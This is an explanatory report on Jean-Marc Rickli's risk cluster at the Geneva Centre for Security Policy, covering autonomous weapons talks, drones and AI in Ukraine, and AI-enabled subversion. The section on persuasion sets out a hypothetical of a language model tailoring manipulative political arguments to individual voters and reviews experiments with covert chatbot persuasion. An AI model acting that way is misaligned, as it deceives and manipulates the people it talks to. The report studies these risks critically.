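# The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's work on AI and emerging risks under Jean-Marc Rickli

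## The centre, its programme on emerging risks and Jean-Marc Rickli

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats, military officers and civil servants in international security. It also hosts unofficial talks between experts from rival states and publishes policy research. Its Global and Emerging Risks cluster studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies change war and the politics between states. Jean-Marc Rickli, a Swiss scholar of international relations, heads the cluster. He has written about weapons that choose their own targets and, later, about AI-driven propaganda and technologies that act on the brain.

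### A foundation with 55 member states

The centre grew out of a nine-month training course for Swiss and foreign officials. The Swiss government designed the course after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met near Geneva in November 1985, having concluded that it had too little expertise in disarmament and international security. In 1995 Adolf Ogi, the Swiss defence minister, launched a foundation to widen the course, and his ministry set it up with the foreign ministry. According to the GCSP's catalogue for 2024, this came one year after the "blue helmet" referendum, in which Swiss voters refused to provide troops for UN peacekeeping. The government saw the foundation as another way to share the international burden. Eleven states each agreed to nominate a member of its council.

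The GCSP was a year old when Switzerland joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme with states outside the alliance, in 1996. The centre then became Switzerland's practical contribution to the Partnership, according to the GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The Foundation Council, made up of 55 states and the Canton of Geneva, meets once a year to approve the accounts and the overall strategy. Its members include the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Ukraine. Most members send their ambassador to the UN in Geneva or to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for negotiating arms control treaties, so the people who oversee the centre are largely the diplomats it hopes to influence. This helps the centre host discreet meetings, but it probably also gives staff a reason to choose their words carefully when a member state is at fault.

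In 2025 the GCSP had an income of about 16.3 million Swiss francs and spent about 16.1 million. The Swiss government is the main funder. Roughly a quarter of the money comes from what the centre calls third parties. These include the council members Austria, Canada, China, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have all made voluntary contributions in recent years. Other money has come from the UN, the European Union, the Saudi foreign ministry, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and private donors. The published accounts have a single line for all contributions, with no breakdown by donor or cluster. Fundraising paid for two new fellows in Rickli's cluster in 2025, but the annual report does not identify the donors.

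Training remains the core of the centre's work. In 2025 about 1,960 people from more than 130 countries took part in 85 seminars and workshops. The longest course, at eight months, is part of a master's degree with the University of Geneva. One department alone held 25 rounds of diplomatic dialogue that year, and another published options for a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. The centre is based in the Maison de la paix, a glass complex in Geneva that it has shared since 2014 with two sister centres, one for demining and one for the governance of armed and police forces. Much of the work happens elsewhere. In 2025 staff also taught online and in countries such as Kenya, Sri Lanka and Brazil, and held some of the dialogue meetings in Brussels and other cities.

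The centre publishes its research in five series, and the differences between them matter when weighing a claim. Geneva Papers are the closest to academic work. Strategic Security Analyses examine one issue through concrete cases, Policy Briefs build towards recommendations, and Tailored Studies are written at a partner's request. In Focus notes are quick analyses, often from a critical angle, and are unlikely to contain new data.

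### Rickli's path to the centre

Rickli worked in the Gulf and studied the security of small states before he turned to AI. He took a master's degree and a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, then taught at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. He next joined the Department of Defence Studies of King's College London, but worked in Doha at the Qatar Joint Command and Staff College. A biography from those years, Gulf Research Centre Cambridge's *Dr. Jean-Marc Rickli*, lists the use of force, small states' foreign policies, risk analysis and energy, financial and cyber security among his interests, but not AI. His latest articles at the time dealt with Gulf energy, cyber security and how small states survive, and he had published a book on coercive air power in the Balkans.

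Rickli was already an associate fellow of the GCSP while he was lecturing for King's, according to an author note on The Portobello Bookshop's page *Khalid Almezaini*, for a book he edited with Almezaini. He took up the full-time post in the late 2010s, but neither the centre's profile of him nor the biographies published by event organisers give the exact year.

His unit also had another name at first. PubAffairs Bruxelles introduced him as Head of Global Risk and Resilience and, in the same paragraph, as an expert for the UN group on autonomous weapons. States created that group in December 2016, so the old title was in use then or later. ImmuniWeb's speaker page, *Jean-Marc Rickli*, lists the unit under the GCSP's Emerging Security Challenges Programme. Technology was only one of that programme's concerns. The *Emerging Security Challenges Programme Fact Sheet* covers food and water security,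 arms proliferation, cyber vulnerabilities and terrorism, and includes a course on human security among the highlights for 2015.

The newer title, Head of Global and Emerging Risks, appears on CERN's *Rickli, Jean-Marc* next to a photograph filed under September 2021, so the change had probably happened by that autumn. Rickli still held the post in June 2026. The name no longer includes "resilience", but the cluster's argument still concludes with it.

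### From threats to risks, and from defence to resilience

GCSP's *Global and Emerging Risks*, the cluster's short statement of purpose, says that an actor poses a threat when it has both the intention and the capability to harm the security of others. If either is missing, there is only a risk.

A group that wants to black out a city but has no way of damaging its power station poses a risk to the station's operator. A neighbouring farmer who owns a heavy crop-spraying drone but wishes nobody harm is also a risk, at least in theory. If the group gets hold of the drone, it has both the intention and the capability to cause damage, and the operator faces a threat.

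Threats, such as an army, missiles or a declared aim, are fairly easy to point to, whereas risks are estimates. The cluster treats a risk as the product of a future event's probability and its utility, a term from decision theory for how good or bad an outcome would be. There is little data on the probability of an attack that has never happened, so two competent analysts can reach very different figures. This is why the GCSP calls risks more subjective than threats "and hence also more numerous". The second claim doesn't quite follow from the first. Subjectivity explains why analysts' lists differ, but the lists are long because actors with either the capability or the intent to do harm are far more common than actors with both.

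According to the cluster, digital, neurological, biological and atomic technologies are advancing fast and spreading widely, which gives small groups and even individuals the means to affect events on the scale of states. Falling prices also increase the number of potential threats, because many more groups with a grudge can afford a capable drone when it is priced for hobbyists rather than militaries.

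Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose that each actor who has the means also has one chance in a thousand of using them in a given year, independently of the others. With *N* such actors, the probability of at least one attack in the year is

1 − 0.999^*N*

For five actors that is about 0.5 per cent, and for five thousand it is over 99 per cent. Real actors imitate and provoke one another, so they are not truly independent, but the danger has still grown greatly even though nobody has become more hostile.

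The cluster therefore calls for a "paradigmatic shift from defence to resilience". Traditional defence needs an opponent that a government can deter, arm against or bargain with. None of these works very well with thousands of possible attackers, most of whom will never attack. But a government can still limit the damage from an attack. For the power station, that means spare transformers, a second line into the city and generators in the hospitals, all of which help equally against a drone, a hacker or a storm.

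This argument is persuasive for damage that people can repair, but it is too broad as a general account of security. The contrast with a Cold War of clear threats is too tidy. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly showed American missiles on their way. The danger that night was a risk in the cluster's own sense, because the United States had the capability to attack but no intention of doing so. The present doesn't fit the contrast neatly either. The GCSP cites the war in Ukraine as one reason the range of potential threats has widened, but Russia's invasion in 2022 was a traditional threat, with clear intention and capability, and Ukraine needed air defences as well as generators. Resilience is also less useful when the harm is too large to absorb, as it could be in an engineered pandemic.

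Resilience is better understood as an addition to defence than as a replacement for it. A third response is to restrict the capability itself through international rules, and Rickli has spent a good deal of time on this.

The cluster divides its work into three areas: traditional geopolitical risk and international conflicts, geopolitical risks for companies, and the effects of disruptive technology on security. It follows AI, synthetic biology (the design or redesign of organisms), neuroscience, quantum computing and nanotechnology. Its writing on AI belongs mostly to the third area but also concerns the first, because the cluster studies what states and armed groups do with the technology.

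### Who speaks for the GCSP on AI

The disclaimer on the centre's staff profile, GCSP's *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, describes experts' views as "solely those of the individuals concerned", and GCSP papers carry a similar notice. A recommendation in a paper by Rickli therefore comes from him and his co-authors, and neither the centre nor its 55 member states have endorsed it.

Readers can also easily credit Rickli's cluster with other people's work. Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher and neuroscientist, runs separate GCSP clusters on transformative technologies, outer space and what he calls the neurophilosophy of global security, and he works on many of the same subjects, including AI and brain-computer interfaces. The GCSP's list of publications for 2025 has eight items under "New Technologies and Emerging Risks", of which Al-Rodhan wrote five and Rickli co-wrote one. Lawyers in the Security and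 Law cluster also published that year on how governments should review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, and the Arms Control and Disarmament cluster advised on military AI.

Al-Rodhan starts from a theory of human nature and extends it to states, while Rickli usually starts from a technology and asks who will get it and what they could do with it. In doing so, he applies the threat and risk argument case by case.

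### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The obvious place to apply it, already in Geneva, was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols, each covering one type of weapon, and a state can join some without joining others. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. States agreed on it before such lasers were a normal part of any arsenal, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have since cited it as proof that a prohibition can come in time.

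CCW members first took up autonomous weapons at three informal meetings of experts, held annually from 2014 to 2016. Specialists briefed diplomats on the technology, the law and the military uses, but the meetings had no power to negotiate. In December 2016 the members created a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

Despite the group's name, its government delegations need not include technical experts. Any member of the convention can take part, and international organisations, campaign groups and research institutes may attend and speak. Rickli represents the GCSP there, and in 2024 the centre delivered a statement on what it called the absolute necessity of requirements for human control under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, according to the GCSP's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Such observers can try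 to persuade delegations but have no part in the decision.

The delegations decide by consensus, so a single state's objection is enough to stop any text, whether it is a treaty, a mandate to negotiate one or a paragraph in a report. Drafts therefore tend towards what the most reluctant military power will accept. Supporters of the rule reply that it keeps those powers in the negotiations, and that a ban without them would bind mainly countries that were never going to build the weapons. Critics and supporters can both cite the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which groups of willing states negotiated outside the CCW after it failed to produce strong enough rules. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

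Talks on autonomous weapons were still under way more than twelve years after the first informal meeting. In September 2026, Burkhalter (2026) still treated a ban as an open question in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* The UN and the Red Cross were alarmed by the prospect of machines that target people without human intervention.

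## Autonomous weapons: the warnings of 2015 to 2019 and the test in Ukraine

On 16 April 2015, Rickli gave a talk titled "Some Considerations of the Impact of LAWS on International Security" in the international security session of the CCW's second informal meeting of experts. LAWS, or lethal autonomous weapons systems, is the UN's term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The programme on the UN disarmament office's page, *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, lists no speaker affiliations, but Rickli was probably still teaching in Doha at the time.

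### Swarms and armed groups

The talk dealt with strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. Autonomous weapons could weaken it through swarming, in which many cheap drones coordinate and attack together. Suppose an air defence battery has 40 interceptors and never misses. If 50 drones attack, 10 get through, but if 100 attack, 60 get through. Doubling the attack lets six times as many drones through, and a defender whose interceptors cost more than the drones can't afford to keep up. Two rivals with such swarms would each have a reason to buy more, and to attack before the other's swarm took off.

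According to Wareham's (2015) *Report on Activities*, a record of the meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, China asked Rickli to say more about swarming and Austria asked about offensive and defensive uses. Greece asked whether a victim could trace an autonomous weapon's attack back to the attacker. If not, deterrence suffers too, because a state cannot threaten to retaliate against an enemy it cannot identify.

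Rickli also warned that armed groups would value autonomous weapons and might use them for terrorism and indiscriminate violence (Chertoff 2018, *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*). Iraq told the same session that Islamic State had already acquired armed drones on the black market. Russia objected that states had agreed a year earlier not to discuss drones at these meetings. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons, but excluding them meant ignoring the most likely way for an armed group to get an autonomous weapon, which is to buy a cheap drone and add software.

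Altmann and Sauer also argued, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, that autonomous weapons would spread easily and make crises more likely to escalate. Rickli returned to the subject in a 2018 magazine article, *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability*.

### Export controls and off-the-shelf parts

Philip Chertoff, an American law student, spent the spring of 2018 at the GCSP and thanked Rickli for his comments on the resulting paper. He thought the UN talks had concentrated on how states would behave and neglected the groups that might get hold of those states' weapons. Professional armies will be slow to hand over control because they want weapons that behave predictably, but a terrorist group that wants to kill at random has no such reason to wait.

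Chertoff's remedy was to add autonomous weapons and their critical components to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of exporting states keeps common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence from its government to export anything on the lists, and the governments inform one another about sales to non-members that they have allowed or refused.

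Chertoff knew that a badly worded entry could do harm. In 2013 the Arrangement's members tried to restrict surveillance software, but defined it so broadly that the rule also covered tools researchers use to find and fix security flaws. The United States did not secure changes until December 2017. Chertoff argued that military autonomous weapons were easier to define and that few states outside the Arrangement, or without similar rules of their own, were developing them.

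Chertoff also answered the harder objection that anyone can buy the parts for an autonomous drone in a shop or online. Parts and blueprints, Chertoff argued, are not enough without tacit knowledge, which people gain only by working with a technology. Drug cartels and Islamic State had modified commercial drones, but crudely; one cartel drone carried its bomb on a string. Islamic State fired chemical weapons, but only after Iraqi militant groups had worked on them for nearly two decades. Chertoff concluded that armed groups would find it easier to acquire a finished autonomous weapon than to build one, and export controls can make acquiring one harder.

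The war in Ukraine supports his point about skill but weakens the case for the remedy. *The War in Ukraine*, a GCSP paper by Rickli and a researcher from his cluster (Rickli and Mantellassi, 2024), reported that between 10 and 80 per cent of attacks with small piloted drones succeed, depending on the pilot. Yet the number of Ukrainian companies making drones rose from seven before the war to as many as 200, with help from hobbyists and volunteers. Many of the early drones were Chinese commercial models, and Russia bought attack drones from Iran. China and Iran do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia, which does, can block its decisions because they require consensus.

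Autonomy also makes tacit knowledge less of a barrier. If software can steer a drone for the last few hundred metres, a group no longer needs a gifted pilot, and software is easy to copy. Export controls may keep advanced military systems from armed groups for some years, but they can do little about a hobby drone with a good camera and a small computer.

### Surrogates, human and mechanical

With Andreas Krieg of King's College London, Rickli developed a wider theory of why states hand over fighting to others. They published it in a 2018 article and a 2019 book, *Surrogate Warfare*. A state that goes to war bears a burden in lives, money and political support. In surrogate warfare the state, which they call the patron, passes some of this burden to a surrogate, such as a militia, a private company, a group of hackers or a machine. American drones in the "war on terror" were technological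 surrogates, because they let the United States attack people in distant countries without risking its own pilots.

The patron often wants to be able to deny responsibility as well, so it has to keep its distance and loses direct control. Detailed daily orders would leave evidence, but without them a surrogate may choose its own targets or provoke an enemy the patron wanted to leave alone.

Rickli and Mantellassi call the IT Army of Ukraine "a perfect example of surrogacy". Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, founded it early in the war by asking hackers and hobbyists everywhere to attack Russian targets. Its Telegram channel, where organisers post targets, had up to 300,000 users, although far fewer probably took part. Members defaced the website of the energy company Gazprom and overloaded Russian train and flight booking services.

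The IT Army took on part of the burden, but it is a poor example of deniability. A minister announced it publicly, and researchers at ETH Zurich found that the Ukrainian authorities housed a core team that coordinated the attacks. Ukraine gave up most of its distance from the attacks and kept more control over them, as the theory would predict. The volunteers still raised the awkward legal question of whether a civilian abroad who disrupts Russian military communications becomes a legitimate target.

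The Wagner Group, a nominally private Russian army, is a clearer example of the drawbacks of distance. It did much of the fighting for the city of Bakhmut, with enormous casualties, and some of its men then mutinied against the Russian leadership in June 2023.

"Surrogate" is a looser term for a drone than for a militia, because a militia can be disloyal to its patron, while a drone has no ambitions of its own. The patron's problem with a drone is reliability. It gets out of control when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee, or when it keeps attacking after its operator has lost contact.

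### AI and nuclear deterrence

The argument about stability matters most for nuclear weapons. Rickli wrote the chapter on AI's "destabilizing prospects" for nuclear strategy in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). The collection, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has contributions by 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States.

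Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to hit back. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide that confidence because they are hard to find. Software might make them easier to find by searching satellite images and sensor data much faster than human analysts can. A government that fears this could put its forces on higher alert or plan to launch them earlier, which would leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

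The fear can do damage even if it is mistaken. Summarising the contributors' views, Boulanin described a state that adopts untested technology or changes its nuclear doctrine merely because it believes a rival's AI could defeat its retaliatory forces. Such beliefs are hard to correct because inspectors can count missiles and silos but have no comparable way to measure how good a rival's software is.

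The contributors generally worried more about armies overlooking the weaknesses of ordinary machine learning than about superintelligent machines. Machine learning systems can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions or when an enemy deceives their sensors. Several contributors thought AI made old nuclear dangers worse without creating new ones, so they recommended familiar measures, such as promises not to use nuclear weapons first and lower alert levels, as well as possible agreements to keep humans in charge of launch decisions.

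In June 2025 Ukraine showed that nuclear forces can be vulnerable even to cheap conventional weapons. Its security service hid more than a hundred small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked air bases, damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, which suggests that such attacks don't automatically lead to nuclear escalation. But one case can't show how a government would react if it thought it was about to lose its whole deterrent.

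### What AI and drones did in Ukraine

When Rickli and Mantellassi published their paper in April 2024, they had two years of evidence from the war. They sorted the military uses of AI into three roles, as they had in an earlier book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. As an analytical enabler, AI collects and interprets data. As a force multiplier, it gives weapons more autonomy. As a disruptor, it produces and spreads convincing false media. By then, both sides had broadcast fake videos of the other's president, with limited effect on the battlefield.

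According to the paper, Ukraine had gained most from the first role. Its main example is GIS Arta, an application that combines data from drones, smartphones and rangefinders. Once Ukrainian forces have identified a target, it sends the order to fire to the nearest suitable weapon, much as a taxi app assigns a driver. This cut the time between a request for fire and the shot almost tenfold. How much of the gain came from AI is less clear, since a good network and a simple rule for choosing the nearest gun would explain a lot of it. The paper also notes that soldiers still had to upload much of the battlefield data by hand.

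Their clearest example of the second role is the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can recognise 64 types of Russian military object. It had reportedly found and attacked targets without human involvement when jamming cut the link to its operator. If so, a type of weapon discussed at the UN since 2014 had already been used in combat. Russia had reportedly built a version of its Lancet attack drone that could also fly in swarms, but the authors judged that true swarming, in which drones adjust to one another as they attack, had not yet been achieved.

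Ordinary piloted drones mattered more. They found 86 per cent of the targets that Ukrainian forces identified. About 90 per cent of the drones were lost, typically after three to six flights, and by one estimate Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 a month.

The paper describes the war as of March 2024, but some of these figures were already old. The GIS Arta figure dates from June 2022, and the loss rate comes from a study of the first five months of the war. The figures for targets and the Saker Scout are from October 2023. Jamming, drone designs and tactics changed greatly between these dates, so the figures together don't describe the war at any one time.

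Rickli and Mantellassi concluded that drones had helped to freeze the front line, which complicates the earlier fear that swarms favour the attacker. Drones were overhead almost all the time, so neither army could easily gather troops for an assault without the other noticing. The fear was better supported at long range, where Russia sent large numbers of Iranian-designed drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences.

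### Whether technology could decide the war

Rickli and Mantellassi concluded that technology could not determine the outcome on its own. Much of Ukraine's early success with drones depended on Russian mistakes. In the first weeks, Russian armoured columns advanced along main roads without enough infantry, air defence or jamming equipment, so Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones could destroy them. Once Russia had organised its defences, Ukraine lost TB2s that cost 2 to 10 million dollars each.

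Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023 was a harder test. Its troops had drones, battlefield software and Western tanks, but they ran into minefields, trenches and well-prepared Russian soldiers, and within two weeks they had lost up to a fifth of the equipment they had committed. Many of the Ukrainian troops had received only five weeks of training. Artillery was still causing over 70 per cent of casualties in the war, and at its peak Russia fired about 60,000 shells a day against Ukraine's 7,000. The authors thought that Ukraine needed more tanks, shells and trained soldiers more urgently than more AI.

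The paper qualifies some of Rickli's earlier work. It lists several expectations from before the war, including that conflict would mostly stay below the level of open war and that states would often fight through surrogates, and cites his book with Krieg for this. Surrogates did appear in Ukraine, but alongside two mass armies. By March 2024, estimated casualties were 200,000 to 300,000 on the Russian side and 130,000 on the Ukrainian side.

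Scholars who see a deeper change can accept almost all of this evidence. Hardly any weapon has decided a major war alone. The machine gun did not decide the First World War, but it changed how every army had to fight. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, drew a comparison with that war in November 2023, when he said that technology had brought the two sides to a stalemate. Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea also supports this view. Ukraine had no working navy, but it used missiles and remote-controlled boats, some apparently with jet-ski engines, to destroy a reported 40 per cent of Russia's naval tonnage there.

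Rickli and Mantellassi partly agreed with this position, writing that a drone revolution was under way, though perhaps not the one scholars had expected. The disagreement is therefore largely about how to judge whether drones have revolutionised war. By 2024 they had not won the war for either side, but they had changed how soldiers moved, hid and attacked.

Events in 2025 strengthened the case that drones were bringing a deeper change in warfare. By then, drones were causing more casualties than artillery in most published estimates, the reverse of what the paper had reported. Both armies were also using cheap devices that keep a drone on its target after jamming has cut the radio link, although a pilot usually still chose the target. The paper had predicted that jamming would push both sides towards autonomy, and to some extent it did. But both armies also found a simpler solution in drones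 that unwind a thin optical fibre as they fly. These have no radio link to jam, so the pilot can stay in control until impact. The paper's main conclusion still held, because neither army had used its drones to achieve a decisive breakthrough.

### Cyberattacks that fell short

Many experts had expected Russia to accompany its invasion with devastating cyberattacks on power stations and other essential services. Rickli and Mantellassi found that most of the attacks that followed only blocked websites or stole and leaked data. By December 2023 researchers had counted 636 attacks against Ukraine and 331 against Russia, but few had any visible effect on the fighting.

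Ukraine was well prepared after years of Russian hacking, and companies such as Microsoft helped to defend it. Russia may also have planned little because it expected to win within days. Serious cyberattacks take a long time to prepare. The ones that cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 took 19 months and two and a half years respectively, so missiles are more practical when an army needs to destroy a target such as a bridge within a week.

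The paper therefore treats cyber operations mainly as tools of subversion, which weaken a country's institutions and public trust from within. They are most useful before a war, while the attacker still has months to look for weak points.

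## AI-enabled influence operations and neurotechnology, 2020 to 2025

Rickli was writing about subversion before the Ukraine paper, and he came to the subject partly through technologies that act on the brain. By 2023 he and his co-authors were arguing that AI and neurotechnology would soon let states, and even individuals, manipulate whole populations cheaply, and that governments needed international rules to prevent this. Researchers have since tested the claim about AI in large experiments, but the claim about neurotechnology is still mostly a prediction.

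### From brain implants to virtual worlds

Neurotechnology means devices that record, imitate or change the activity of the nervous system. In *Neurotechnologies and Future Warfare*, a December 2020 commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Rickli described three military uses. Electrical stimulation might help soldiers learn faster or cope with stress, and brain scans might help interrogators detect lies. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine, might let a pilot direct drones by thought. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had enabled a paralysed woman to fly a simulated F-35 in 2015, and in a 2018 simulation one person controlled three aircraft and received signals back from them. Rickli also worried about "brain-hacking", in which an attacker reads or alters neural information through such a device, and called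 for international rules on brain data.

His next subject was the metaverse, a proposed network of immersive virtual worlds. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to pursue the idea. Five months later, *Our Digital Future* (Rickli and Mantellassi, 2022) warned that headsets able to track eye movements, gestures and bodily reactions would reveal what holds a person's attention and what upsets them. Companies could use this information to sell advertising, and states could use it for propaganda. Rickli and Mantellassi wanted developers to build in safeguards from the start, because governments had found it hard to correct social media afterwards. Few people have since moved their lives into virtual worlds. The worry about profiling applies at least as well to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared eight months after the paper, because users volunteer a great deal about themselves.

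Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi (2023), in *Neurotechnologies*, examined how to govern neurotechnology. More than 700,000 people were using cochlear implants to hear, but most brain-computer interfaces were still years from the market. The OECD had agreed nine non-binding principles for responsible innovation. Chile had gone further and amended its constitution to protect "neurorights" such as mental privacy. Critics replied that existing rights to privacy and freedom already cover the mind, and that a strict right to mental integrity could prevent neurosurgeons from operating. The UN Human Rights Council has since moved closer to the critics' view. When it called for guidelines on neurotechnology, it stressed the use of existing human rights law, according to GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*.

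Military neurotechnology is still at an early stage. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology Military Domain* (2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, treated military use as increasingly likely in the near future. In *The Brain as a Battlefield* (2026), Rickli, Knappe and colleagues judged defence applications less mature than civilian ones and left open whether their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks.

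### The argument of "Peace of Mind"

Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser (2023) made the argument most fully in *Peace of Mind*, published that August. They proposed "subversion control" as a counterpart to arms control. Following Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist then at ETH Zurich, they defined subversion as the secret use of weaknesses in an adversary's institutions or society to turn them against it.

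According to the brief, four things used to limit subversion. It took a lot of resources, because agents needed training and years to work their way into an institution. It took coordination to combine many small operations into one large effect. It also required scope, meaning an audience big enough to shift national opinion, and granularity, meaning messages that fit the beliefs and weak points of particular people. Only powerful states could manage all this, and even they usually achieved little. The brief predicted that AI would loosen every limit by writing content, running networks of fake accounts and profiling individuals, and that neurotechnology might later give direct access to the brain.

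They then argued that the law of war does not cover campaigns that only change beliefs, because it defines attacks and weapons largely through physical force and visible damage. A government also can't easily tell when such a campaign has begun or prove who is behind it. A government that might be under attack at any moment, and could deny an attack of its own, has a reason to strike first.

The legal gap is narrower than this suggests. The law of war applies mainly during armed conflict and has long permitted propaganda. In peacetime, international law already forbids states from intervening coercively in one another's affairs, although states disagree about whether lies aimed at voters count as coercion. The claim about striking first is also weaker than the nuclear argument it is modelled on, because a surprise propaganda campaign leaves the other side just as able to respond in kind,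 whereas a surprise missile attack might destroy the enemy's missiles. Cheap and deniable tools probably encourage constant low-level interference more than a rush to strike first.

The brief defines cognitive warfare as any subversion operation that aims to affect people's understanding and decision-making for strategic ends. Information warfare controls the flow of information, while cognitive warfare aims to control how people respond to it. For example, blocking a television station during a crisis would be information warfare, while teaching its viewers over several years to distrust every broadcaster would be cognitive warfare.

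The first of the five recommendations is subversion control, meaning rules of responsible behaviour, red lines and some outright bans. Under the other four, states would build resilience, beginning in basic schooling, and regulate AI and neurotechnology more closely. Researchers would work out what an "attack", a "weapon" or an "injury" means when the target is the mind. Governments would monitor new technology and employ people who understand both the science and the politics, which is the purpose of the GCSP's Polymath Initiative.

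### A million conversations

AI seems to loosen the limit on granularity most. Suppose a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to oppose sending weapons to an ally. If it employs 200 people who each hold 25 online conversations a day, it reaches 5,000 voters a day and needs 200 days to reach a million.

A language model could hold all of those conversations in a day. It could ask each voter what worries them, then tell a nurse that the money would pay for hospital beds and tell the mother of a teenage boy that conscription comes next. If the nurse lost interest, the model could try another argument and record which one worked on people like her. The brief anticipates something similar, with models learning which topics, prompts and times of day leave a person most open to manipulation.

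The example holds only if tailored arguments persuade much better than good general ones and if voters will talk to the machine at all.

### What Russian campaigns achieved

The brief concedes that the effects of cognitive operations are difficult to measure. Its main evidence that such operations work is Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, when fake accounts run by the Internet Research Agency drew more than 263.5 million engagements on Facebook and Instagram. An engagement is a like, a share or a comment, and one user can produce hundreds. The total shows that the campaign reached people but doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's vote.

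Gregory Eady and colleagues came closer to measuring that in a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, which linked the survey answers of about 1,500 Americans to the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. It covered only Twitter and did not measure the effect of the Democratic Party emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, but it is much better evidence about votes than a count of engagements.

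Maschmeyer's own research also supports the brief less than its footnotes suggest. In a 2021 article he argued that subversion involves a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Operators who hurry or try for a bigger effect are more likely to be caught or to lose control of the result. Russian cyber operations in Ukraine were mostly too slow, weak or unpredictable to be of much strategic use. Rickli and colleagues cite Russia's failure there but attribute it to limits that new technology is removing. AI does make messages cheaper and faster to write, but it does less for control, because whoever starts a rumour still can't decide who will believe it or what they will do next.

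### Experiments with persuasive AI

When the brief appeared, there was little direct evidence on how well chatbots persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest early test. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

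Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling it to give plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, so a well-informed general argument would probably have persuaded the nurse in the example almost as much. Other research on tailoring is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another.

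Conversation increased persuasion more than personal data did. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. The brief's concern about individual dialogue on a large scale was therefore justified, but its emphasis on profiling now looks misplaced. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Models have since become more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared them with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 conversations. The models moved opinions about five points further, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months later, about 14 per cent of the models' effect remained,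 while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to hear an argument, but Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to a hidden campaign. The experiment divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

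One point could still decide a close election. But the experimenters controlled the chatbot that people were using every day, and few foreign governments can expect to have that control. In ordinary life, people can ignore a persuasive chatbot or close the window. Tadepalli found no evidence of large persuasive effects outside experiments, even though any campaign or intelligence agency can now use the technology. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described American campaigns using AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them.

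The brief's prediction has therefore come true only in part. AI has greatly reduced the effort persuasion takes and can now argue better than experts, but getting people's attention is still hard.

### Could states control subversion?

A treaty would need a clear definition of what it bans, and Rickli and colleagues admit that there is no agreed definition of cognitive warfare. Their own is so broad that it could cover a brain implant hacked by an enemy, a network of fake accounts or a long effort to discredit a country's courts. They also quote a stricter view, that weaponised neuroscience distinguishes cognitive warfare from other kinds, which would exclude their main example, the Facebook and Instagram campaign of 2016. Their definition of subversion requires secrecy, but much of the Islamic State recruitment they cite as another example was open propaganda.

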